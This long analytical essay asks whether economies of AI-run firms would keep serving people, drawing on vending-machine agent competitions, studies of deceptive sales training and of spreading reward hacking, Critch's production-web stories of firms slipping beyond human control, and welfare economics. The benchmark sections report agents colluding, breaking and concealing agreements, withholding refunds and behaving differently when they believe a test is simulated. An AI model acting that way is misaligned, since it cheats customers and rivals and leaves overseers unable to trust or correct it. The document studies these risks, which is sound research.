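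If customers buy 300 bottles and the three machines share the sales equally at $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents a bottle on 100 bottles, or $65. A seller who charges a cent less takes nearly every customer and makes 64 cents a bottle, or close to $192 in total. The others then have to cut their prices too, and soon nobody makes a profit. That gives each seller a reason to propose a new truce, even though each can again gain by breaking it.

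Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. Opus 5 matched the lower price, and Sol asked management to punish it. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 then proposed that each seller stock different products. It turned down another price floor because that might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which can also forbid dividing up a market. It then offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on the most profitable items. It dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention this for a week. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

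Press reports have confused Opus 5's result in the solo test with its result in the Arena competition. Its average balance of $11,182, a record, comes from five runs of the solo test. In the Arena round of 24 July, Sol reportedly came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both give the solo figure as the outcome of the competition. This makes Opus 5, the most ruthless of the three, look like the winner.

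### Whether misconduct pays

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while paying refunds and telling suppliers the truth, so an agent does not have to cheat customers or suppliers to win. Sol also won while paying refunds. TechRepublic reports that it refunded $655 over six Arena runs, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per run, or roughly 1.5% of a $7,000 balance, so ignoring customers saved it very little. Sol was not a model of honesty, though, because it broke a price floor it had proposed.

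Lying to suppliers probably pays much better. A 40% discount, like the one Opus 4.6 obtained, would cut the cost of a $1.50 drink to 90 cents. At a selling price of $2.15, the profit per bottle would rise from 65 cents to $1.25. GPT-5.5 did well without such lies, but it might have done better with them. Comparing different models can't settle this, because they also differ in how well they keep the machine stocked and avoid fraud. A better experiment would run one model twice, with and without a rule against lying and collusion, and compare the balances.

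Some of the misconduct helps customers. A cartel that holds drinks at $2.15 overcharges everyone who buys one, and the agent that breaks the cartel brings the price down. Opus 5's 11 broken truces show that its promises to rivals were unreliable, but a competition authority would have wanted all three sellers to undercut one another from the start. Withheld refunds and successful price-fixing are better evidence of decoupling, because in both cases the agent's balance rises at the customer's expense.

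### Objections to the simulation

An instruction to do "whatever it takes" invites ruthlessness, and an agent might reasonably take it as permission to compete aggressively, much as honest people bluff at poker. But GPT-5.5 did not need to cheat customers to follow it, so the instruction leaves room for decent behaviour. Companies may also give agents similar instructions. Kolt's example of a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million is hardly gentler. The wording does matter, and TechRepublic cites a separate test in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour of AI managers in every model tested. The Vending-Bench results therefore describe agents whose owners have asked only for profit.

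The simulation also has no law enforcement. A real company that fixed prices could face fines, and in some countries its managers could go to prison. Real customers could complain publicly about a missing refund. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected a penalty, so a credible authority might have prevented some of the cartels. Andon Labs observes that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing. The difference matters in a firm that nobody can watch closely, because fear of punishment won't restrain an agent that expects to get away with it.

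Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct more because it is easy to detect than because it is seriously harmful. If so, stricter enforcement would push the misconduct towards whatever is hardest to check.

The most difficult objection is that models may behave differently if they believe they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that expects no real victims may act worse than it would in a real shop, or better if it suspects that somebody is examining its conduct. Petersson answers, according to TechFeed, that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so reliably. This is a fair point, but it leaves unknown how much, and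 in which direction, the models' behaviour would differ in a real shop.

In Anthropic's own assessment, Opus 5 had shown the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. This is compatible with the Arena results because a standard audit puts a model through many short situations, whereas the Arena combines a profit target, competitors and weak supervision over a simulated year. An automated firm would face conditions more like those in the Arena.

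### Models trained to win customers

In Vending-Bench, the model is instructed to earn money. A company could also train its model on commercial results, so that it learns to do whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches based on real product descriptions. Another language model played the customers and chose between competing pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches.

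In the leading sales result, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A deceptive pitch might name a material that isn't in the product description. Similar experiments with election messages produced a 4.9% gain in vote share and 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, though a percentage that large may reflect a low starting point. The models produced this deception despite instructions to stay truthful.

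This result weakens the objection that agents behave badly only when the prompt is ruthless. The prompt asked for honesty, but the training rewarded sales and had the stronger effect. This is a form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem. The reward, based on customers' choices, measured persuasion but not accuracy, and accuracy declined.

The experiment left out some things that make honesty profitable. The simulated customers judged only the pitch and never received the product, so they could not return it, warn others or buy elsewhere next time. Real sellers of cheap, frequently bought goods depend on repeat customers and have more reason to be accurate. The simulation is closer to the real market for products that people buy once or whose quality they can never check. The experiment also used much smaller models than those that would run a firm, which leaves open whether better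 models would find honest ways to persuade.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from much simpler software. Pricing algorithms became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied how the stations' margins, the difference between pump price and wholesale cost, changed.

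The researchers had detailed price records but no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. A station that starts changing its prices more often, in smaller steps, and responding faster to its neighbours has probably adopted an algorithm. Stations may also adopt software because their local market is changing, which would make the software's own effect hard to isolate. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict adoption at that station, since a brand's head office is unlikely to act because of conditions in one station's local market.

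Adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about €1.12 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive part, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no local rival. Margins rose only at stations that had one, which suggests that the algorithms weakened competition. The increase took about a year to develop, which suggests that the algorithms gradually learned that rivals respond quickly to price cuts and that the cuts win few customers. This did not require anyone to propose a price floor, as Sol did, or the software to exchange messages.

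The study has limits as a guide to automated firms. People still owned and ran the stations, and the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software rather than observing it directly. Some stations may also have used the same supplier's software. Even so, the study is evidence that the harm occurs outside simulations, because the software helped raise each station's margin at drivers' expense.

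### Cheating that spreads between agents

A business like the Stockholm café uses several agents, and a large automated firm might use thousands. If one agent finds a way to raise its score without doing the work, the others may copy it. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, with 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Preregistration means fixing the plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

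Vaid began with agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. After they saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% of them cheated. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting the work of an agent that cheats gave little protection in Vaid's experiments, possibly because even rejected work shows the other agents that the method exists. A supervisor who catches every instance of cheating afterwards may therefore still be too late, unless the system also keeps agents from seeing one another's shortcuts.

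The result casts doubt on the common practice of approving AI for commercial use by testing one copy of a model by itself. An agent that behaves well alone for a year can still pick up a shortcut from another agent on its team. Human employees also learn bad habits from colleagues, but a team of copies of one model is less likely to include a member who objects.

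## How could a whole economy of automated firms stop serving people?

A firm that treats people badly usually loses customers or staff. If firms sold mostly to other firms and employed nobody, neither loss would matter much to them. Scott Alexander, the blogger who described the ascended economy, gives the smallest example. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to dig up steel. They trade with each other for money or by barter. The two could keep trading indefinitely and cover more and more land with robots and steel, whether or not anybody else wanted them. A group of firms that supply one another and need no human workers or customers is called a closed loop.

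Whether a loop does harm depends on what happens to its surplus. Suppose a robot takes 1 tonne of steel to build and produces 3 tonnes before it wears out. Replacing it uses 1 tonne, which leaves a surplus of 2. The loop stays the same size and is useful if people take that surplus for bridges and saucepans. If it goes into more robots instead, their number triples with each generation, and one robot becomes about 59,000 after ten generations. Real steelmakers and machinery makers already supply each other, and people get the surplus because they work in these firms, own them and can pay for what they make.

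Alexander doubted that an economy would become a closed loop of firms trading only with each other. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones supplied those companies, and so on, so every firm serves people directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay for a loop, but Alexander saw no reason why anyone would want one, so it would have to form by accident. He knew of a small accident in which two pricing programs kept raising their prices in response to each other, pushing a book about fly genetics above $20 million, but only the asking price rose. A loop that made physical goods would also need ore, power and land that someone already owns.

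His argument explains why firms start out serving people. It doesn't show that they will go on doing so after they find other customers.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells a story in which a closed loop forms without an accident. Software companies develop an assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle disputes. Firms in nearly every industry hand management over to it, sometimes including the chief executive's job, and firms that hold back fall behind.

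The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can run without input from any other company, and Critch calls the group the production web. One firm writes engineering software that improves the management software. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

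At this stage people are doing well. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes the firms hard to challenge in court, because American courts mostly judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even the firms' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms have well-defended sites and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The firms no longer have to keep people content, and they do less and less for them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

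Some of these steps have already happened on a small scale. Others are extrapolated from similar cases elsewhere, and Critch simply assumes a few.

| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes over management | Observed on a small scale | AI agents manage a few shops and a café, where people do the physical work |
| Slower firms fail | Extrapolated | Competition does remove costly firms, but Anthropic's AI shopkeeper lost money |
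| Automated firms trade mainly with one another | Extrapolated | Stock-trading programs do this, on exchanges that people run |
| Auditors can't follow the records | Extrapolated | Some trading is already too fast to follow live, but it leaves records |
| Countries relax their rules to attract the firms | Early signs | Argentina and Delaware are considering laws for AI-run companies |
| Shutdown becomes too costly | Extrapolated | Oil and tobacco companies have resisted regulation for decades |
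| The firms need no human labour or customers | Stipulated | No such group of firms exists |
| The firms stop benefiting people and exhaust what they live on | Stipulated | Ordinary firms pollute, but they still depend on people |

The least explained step is how the firms go from supplying people cheaply to ignoring them. The former employees have their retirement money, and a firm that maximises production has no obvious reason to refuse it. The switch to digital currencies might explain the change if the web stopped accepting ordinary money, but the ending is the same in another version of the story where the firms keep using banks.

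### Why Critch told the story four times

In the version above, software replaces managers before engineers. In a second version it replaces engineers first, and one of the automated firms later develops the management software. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their fastest customers, so the firms never need a currency of their own.

The fourth version takes about two years. A fictional company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use it to set up organisations with no staff, which find business deals and take a share of the profit. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150, they do business with almost every major company. They build free houses and give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. In the second year, they start covering the Earth with factories that build factories,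 each producing five more a day. At that rate, if materials never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. No real industry grows nearly that fast, and Critch takes no position on how quickly such events could happen.

The four versions differ in who does what and when, but competitive pressure to produce drives all of them. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and the group still arrives.

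In the dinner example, persuading one friend to skip the meal may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Similarly, Critch argues, fixing or closing one company may achieve little if a competitor takes over its role. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

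Four stories by one writer can't show that a process is robust, because the writer chose each ending. Better evidence would come from industries in which firms tried to resist automation and failed, or in which a rule stopped the process. Critch himself cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. In the restaurant example, everyone already wants to go to the restaurant, but firms under competitive pressure may all dislike where they are heading. They could then welcome a rule that binds them all.

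### When countries compete for automated firms

A rule that binds every firm needs a government willing to keep it. In the version with automated banks, governments demand regular reports on how the firms spend their money and how this benefits society. Some countries ask for less to attract the firms, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance.

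For example, suppose two countries each collect 100 in tax from automated firms, and each has an oversight rule that prevents harm worth 30 to its own people. If one country drops its rule, firms paying 50 in tax move there.

| | Other country keeps its rule | Other country drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 130 | 80 |
| Drop the rule | 150 | 100 |

Each country does better by dropping the rule, whatever the other does, so both end up with 100 when they could have had 130. If the rule were worth more than 50 to each country, both would keep it. Whether countries drop the rule therefore depends on how easily firms can move and how much of the harm falls within the country. Pollution that drifts across a border makes dropping the rule more tempting, because neighbours suffer part of the damage.

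The interest in AI-run companies in Argentina and Delaware fits the start of such a race, but it is weak evidence because both proposals still require at least one person and neither shows that a stricter country has relaxed its rules. Countries with many consumers can also apply their rules to everything that firms sell there, wherever the firms have their offices, as they already do with food and toys. This works only as long as the firms want those customers, so it would not restrain a closed loop.

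### Shutting the firms down

In *TASRA*, Critch and Stuart Russell retell the story with firms whose software copies the mixed aims of human business leaders instead of just maximising production. This version is easier to believe, because a company could train software on its executives' past decisions. The danger could also be harder to see, because a good imitation of a respected executive looks like good management. But those executives made their decisions when staff could resign and customers could complain, and aims copied from them may be safe only while that remains true.

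In this version, people are still alive when they realise what is happening, and they have to agree on when and how to stop the firms. In the best case, shutting them down brings decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine. In the worst case, people go to war with the firms or die out before they can organise a defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains why people might wait too long to intervene. Once AI-managed firms set the pace of competition, other firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to run things themselves, and switching the systems off would cut off their own livelihoods. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that live on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the tree.

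Examples from real economies support parts of this argument. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies together cut the value of the American stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. No single company was responsible, which supports the idea that automated systems can produce an outcome nobody chose. But people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. The oil industry shows how hard it is to close down something people depend on, but it has millions of customers and employees, so it can't show how firms would behave without human customers or employees.

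Depending on a system is also different from losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A city depends completely on its water company but can still replace the managers. On this account, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The shutdown problem in *TASRA* would meet that standard only if every form of shutdown were impossible, and an expensive shutdown is still possible.

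In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch calls this process "industrial dehumanization". He puts a 44% probability on it making human extinction unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. The number is a personal judgement, and the 2021 stories don't provide a way to check it. He expects this outcome because he thinks a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people will be content with it. That answers Alexander, who couldn't see why anyone would pay for a closed loop. It also differs from the earlier account, in which nobody chose the outcome, because some powerful people would now accept it.

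### Why economies have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues fill in much of what the production web leaves out about money. They start by explaining why economies serve people. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas all wanted to earn a living, and the customer has earned money too. People also influence the economy deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and their choice of employer, but they think the need for human workers matters more than any of these. They say its importance is easy to miss because no modern economy has ever been without it, which also makes the claim hard to test.

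Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do the rest too, displaced workers may have no better job to move into. Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on firms to replace people with AI. Human supervision slows a firm down. An expert takes years to train, while software can be copied cheaply. Employers owe their staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe software none of these. Expectations add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will turn to AI sooner.

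If wages then disappear, people lose their main source of spending money. Whether that leaves them poor depends on what replaces it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households spend 70. Output grows tenfold to 1,000, and household spending doubles to 140 through dividends and benefits. People are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so most firms have little reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If competition from AI firms also made food, housing and energy five times as expensive, the disempowerment would be absolute, because a household that spent everything on these could buy only 40% as much as before.

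An economic model in Restrepo (2025) supports part of this argument. If computers can do all economically valuable work, labour's share of national income in the model eventually falls to zero. Wages don't necessarily fall to zero, because they settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising pay in the early years wouldn't show that wages will hold up later. The fall in labour's share is still a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues report that the share has stayed near 60% of American output for over a century.

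They make a similar argument about governments, which have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. They suggest that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend the vote, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil-rich countries offer a rough test. Equatorial Guinea has had large oil revenues alongside widespread poverty and authoritarian rule, while Norway has used its oil money to support a generous welfare state. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income if they exist before it arrives.

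### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if machines did all the work, the income would go to the people who own them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. He expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but still held by people. He thinks extreme concentration, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI does what its users want.

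*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for giving AI agents a corporate form, similarly argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

Kulveit replies that shares and taxes are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on. People can also own something in name only. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant in the discussion objects that the way British kings lost power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift, since one was beheaded and another overthrown.

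Both sides also cite the English aristocracy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says in an interview published by Robert Wiblin that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Matthew Barnett, in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, replies that individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off. He thinks people could live on their property as retired people do, under laws that protect them from AI systems just as laws now protect people from each other. But laws against theft protect retired people partly because the powerful need the same laws themselves, which weakens the comparison. Automated firms would need their own reason to keep laws that protect people's property.

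Davidson also argues that a few heads of government and company bosses, with honest AI advisers, would see the danger coming and could agree to prevent it. A reply in the same exchange is that they might carry on anyway, because a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if an AI system took over afterwards. Once some leaders make that bargain, the others have to follow or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to share the gains. These are real obstacles, but governments have sometimes overcome similar ones, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

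Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In this version, around 20 leading AI companies sell systems that don't seek power but only partly serve their users. The systems flatter people and play down the long-term danger, and customers prefer them to more honest ones. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own aims. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI staying slightly misaligned even with millions of AI researchers available to work on the problem.

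A sociological criticism of gradual scenarios also applies to the production web. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, the public slides towards disaster without strikes, mass movements or serious political conflict, although earlier technologies provoked all of these. Expectations alone can change events, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of automated firms might therefore lead to strict laws or violent conflict long before a closed loop existed.

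Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and argued that firms would weaken the resistance by using their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Their argument explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's point is stronger against the first version of the production web, in which people stay content until it is too late, than against the version with automated banks, in which people demand a shutdown and are refused.

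In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticises economists because many of their models assume that property is secure, that only people consume and that people's preferences are stable. Advanced AI might own capital and spend it on its own goals, and it might change what people want as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. In Kulveit's example, a forecast relies on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, so the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%.

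That calculation treats the assumptions as independent and any single mistake as enough to reverse the conclusion. The same method also makes the production web look unlikely. If each of the eight steps in the earlier table had an 80% chance, all eight would happen only about 17% of the time. Critch would answer that most steps can happen in more than one way, so blocking one route would leave others open. But a single well-enforced law, such as a requirement for accounts that people can read, could also interrupt several steps at once.

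## Would customers, prices and owners keep automated firms serving people?

Many economists think an automated economy would stay useful to people because firms need buyers to make a profit, and the profit belongs to their owners. A steelworks may sell only to a robot maker, and the robot maker only to a mine, but people at the end of the chain have to pay for something they want. Without them, the last firm has no revenue and stops ordering, and the firms behind it close one after another. Owners are a second safeguard, because shareholders in a company that piles up robots nobody will buy can sell their shares, vote out the board or demand the cash. On this view, firms would still have to satisfy customers and owners if software replaced their managers.

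### Inputs that people own

The economist Robert Murphy used this reasoning against Scott Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for FEE, a free-market educational foundation. Alexander had imagined two firms that trade steel and mining robots with each other and spread without limit. Murphy's main reply is that steel comes from ore, and somebody owns the mine. If people own the raw materials, robots can't multiply without people's consent. If people don't want robots to fill the solar system, they can extend property rights to space. Murphy compares the firms' unlimited growth to overgrazing on public land, which happens because no private owner can refuse access.

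Murphy also argues from the view, held by economists in his tradition since Carl Menger's work in 1871, that resources get their value from the products customers want. Vineyard land is expensive because people value the wine, rather than the reverse, as older economists would have said. Drinkers' demand leads winemakers to bid for grapes and growers to bid for land. By the same logic, steel is valuable only because it eventually helps to make something a customer wants, and a firm that turns it into unwanted robots makes a loss. Murphy concludes that machines would control only the resources they had earned by supplying people.

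Murphy adds two objections that he calls quibbles: a loop that wastes nothing would break the laws of thermodynamics, and robots and steel that always traded one for one would earn no return. Neither objection applies to a loop that takes in fresh ore and energy and produces a surplus.

Murphy (2016) discussed the article in a blog post, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, and a reader asked what would stop efficient robots from buying all the land they needed. The robots could sell people excellent goods and spend the proceeds on land and mines without breaking any law. If automated firms bought 1% of people's remaining land every year, people would own half their original land after 69 years and a tenth after about 230, even though every seller had agreed to the price. Murphy answered that robots are property. He compared them to enslaved workers in 1855, who could not have formed a separate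 economy by accident because their owners would first have had to free them. He did not think humanity need worry if somebody in 2300 chose to release robots to explore the solar system.

Murphy's answer works as long as attentive humans own the robots. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, the post Murphy was criticising, describes an automated investment fund that takes people's money and, with luck, returns more of it a couple of years later. The savers own whatever the fund buys, so they still have a claim on its land. But a saver who looks only at the return may never ask what the companies make. Murphy's reply about released robots is weaker, because one owner's consent doesn't protect the neighbours, who would have to compete with the robots for land and power.

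### What Kantorovich's theorem proves

Murphy's claim that prices trace back to customers has an exact counterpart in mathematics. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich began working it out in 1939 to plan factory production, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. McAllester applies it to an economy in which nobody works or manages.

The model has a list of commodities and a list of processes that turn some commodities into others. Process k runs at a rate zₖ, which can't be negative. For each unit of running, it uses Inₖᵢ of commodity i and makes Outₖᵢ. Nature supplies an endowment, such as land. What remains of commodity i after firms have taken what they need is

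xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

No xᵢ can be negative, because firms can't use more than there is. If xᵢ is zero, firms use up all of the commodity and consumers get none, as with engines that carmakers never sell separately. McAllester calls such a commodity internal. Consumers get whatever is left of the others, and pᵢ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. The aim is to maximise Σ pᵢxᵢ, which is consumption weighted by price. An internal commodity has a pᵢ of zero, so making more engines doesn't raise this sum unless more cars reach consumers.

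Suppose an economy has ten units of water. Each unit can make either one unit of food, which consumers buy for 3, or two machine parts, which consumers don't buy. If the price of food stays at 3, the best plan is to turn all the water into food, for a total value of 30.

Consumers never buy the water itself, but one more unit of it would make one more unit of food, so it is worth 3. This is its shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce input in an optimisation. At that price, a food maker spends 3 on water, sells the food for 3 and breaks even. A parts maker would spend 3 on water and earn nothing, so nobody makes parts.

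A theorem by the Soviet economist Kantorovich covers every economy of this form. A plan is locally optimal, meaning that no small change can improve it, if and only if there are shadow prices for the internal commodities at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Processes break even after paying for all scarce inputs, so the owners of the water still receive 30. Separate firms that each consider only their own profit at these prices therefore have no reason to depart from a plan that a central planner would choose.

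The result depends on valuing internal commodities only for what they contribute to consumption. Suppose each machine part instead counts for 2 in the economy's metric. A unit of water now earns 4 when made into parts and 3 when made into food. Parts makers bid the price of water up to 4, so food makers lose 1 on every unit and all the water goes into parts.

| | Parts credited only for consumption | Parts credited at 2 each |
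|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 food | 20 parts |
| Price of water | 3 | 4 |
| Measured output | 30 | 40 |
| Value of consumption | 30 | 0 |

Measured output has risen by a third, but people have nothing to eat. The parts makers also break even, paying 4 for water and earning 4 in credits, so balanced books don't show that an economy is serving anyone.

A positive price for parts can be correct. Suppose a unit of water combined with two parts makes three units of food instead of one. The best plan then uses five units of water to make ten parts and combines these with the other five units of water to make 15 units of food, worth 45. The shadow price of water rises to 4.5 and that of a part to 2.25, which is more than the 2 in the faulty metric. That metric was faulty because it valued parts whether or not they led to any food. Someone who saw only the price of a part could not tell whether parts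 helped to make food.

Murphy would ask who pays for the useless parts. If people own the water, a parts maker has to offer them something they value at more than 3, and they don't value machine parts that highly. The faulty metric can therefore take over only if the parts makers already own the water, or if its owners accept shares or credits that they never exchange for anything they want. The second possibility is easier to miss when goods take years to arrive. McAllester's model doesn't include the future, but real firms build machines now to make consumer goods later. The price of a machine therefore depends on a forecast, and firms could keep justifying more machines by predicting food that is always a few years away.

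### What the theorem leaves out

McAllester acknowledges that the theorem tests a plan only against small changes, so a plan can pass without being the best. Suppose people would pay 5 for a unit of drinking water, but all ten units go into food, where a unit is worth 3. Because nobody offers water to consumers, its consumer price counts as zero, and moving a unit from food to drinking looks like a loss of 3 when it would be a gain of 2. The theorem also doesn't explain how an economy would reach a good plan. Prices change as quantities change, so somebody has to keep measuring them, and firms make profits and losses along the way. McAllester regards how to keep that process aimed at consumption as an unsolved design problem.

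Unequal incomes can distort the aim itself. If a rich household will pay 4 for flowers grown with one unit of water, and a hungry household can pay only 3 for food grown with the same water, the best plan by this measure is to grow the flowers. Harms without a price, such as pollution, don't count unless someone adds clean air to the list of commodities. The theorem also takes people's wants as given, so a firm that persuades customers to pay 6 for a useless tonic appears to create twice as much value as one that sells food.

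A more general result, the first welfare theorem, gives conditions under which competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no feasible change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. To prove it, suppose that such a change existed. The person who gains must be getting something that costs more than what they bought before, or they would have bought it already. Nobody else's new purchases can cost less than their old ones, or they could already have afforded the new ones and a little extra. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total. But firms that maximise profit have already chosen the production worth most at those prices, so the change isn't feasible.

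The proof assumes that everything that affects welfare has a price and that no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices. It also assumes that people know what they want, always want a little more of something, and choose for themselves. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how advanced AI could break these assumptions and restates the theorem with each one made explicit.

One condition fails when an AI agent shops for someone using a proxy for what that person wants. Perrier shows that if the agent's score for every affordable basket is within 5 euros of what the basket is worth to the person, the person gets at most 10 euros less value than the best basket would have given. The loss reaches 10 euros when the agent overrates the basket it buys by 5 euros and underrates the best one by 5. This limit is reassuring only if the score is accurate for every basket the person could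 afford, including unusual ones, because an agent maximising the score tends to pick the baskets it overrates most.

Another fails when a firm can change what people want or believe without paying for the effect. Perrier's example is an AI service that also shapes its users' attention and preferences. Its prices may be low and its market may clear while its users become worse off. A third problem is weak verification. If AI can forge certificates of quality that buyers can't tell from real ones, genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price, a problem the economist George Akerlof described in goods whose quality buyers can't see. Competition then rewards the seller who can produce a convincing certificate most cheaply.

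Perrier points out that a failed condition removes the guarantee of efficiency but doesn't prove that the outcome is inefficient. The guarantee is also modest, because an outcome in which one person owns all ten units of food and everyone else starves still counts as efficient. Feeding anyone else would take food from the owner. Someone also has to decide whose welfare counts. If an AI system's preference for machine parts counted alongside people's preferences, turning all the water into parts could be efficient too.

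### Firms that dismiss one another's customers

Prices can direct firms towards people's needs only if people have money to spend. Brady (2026) describes a widely read essay by James Van Geelen, founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. They imagine AI taking many office workers' jobs and enriching the owners of computing power. The result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts while consumer demand fails.

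Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why firms might keep automating even if they could foresee the lost sales, since most of those losses fall on rivals. Suppose software saves a firm 40 on each job it automates, and each dismissed worker spends 60 less on the industry's products. Two firms share the market equally, so each loses 30 in sales whenever either of them automates a job. The table shows one firm's change in profit per job.

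| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep workers | 0 | −30 |
| Automate | +10 | −20 |

Each firm gains 10 by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and each ends up 20 worse off. Even if they foresee this and promise not to automate, each gains by breaking the promise. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss of 60. With ten firms, a firm that automates bears only 6 of that loss, so the gain from automating alone rises from 10 to 34.

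This version leaves out the cost of fitting software into a business. When that cost is included, firms automate only some jobs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that automating a job saves 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales. Suppose also that the cost of fitting in the software is spread evenly across jobs, from 0 for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. The model then gives these results.

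| Firms in the market | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per job, averaged over all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| Very many | Nearly 70% | Almost 0 |

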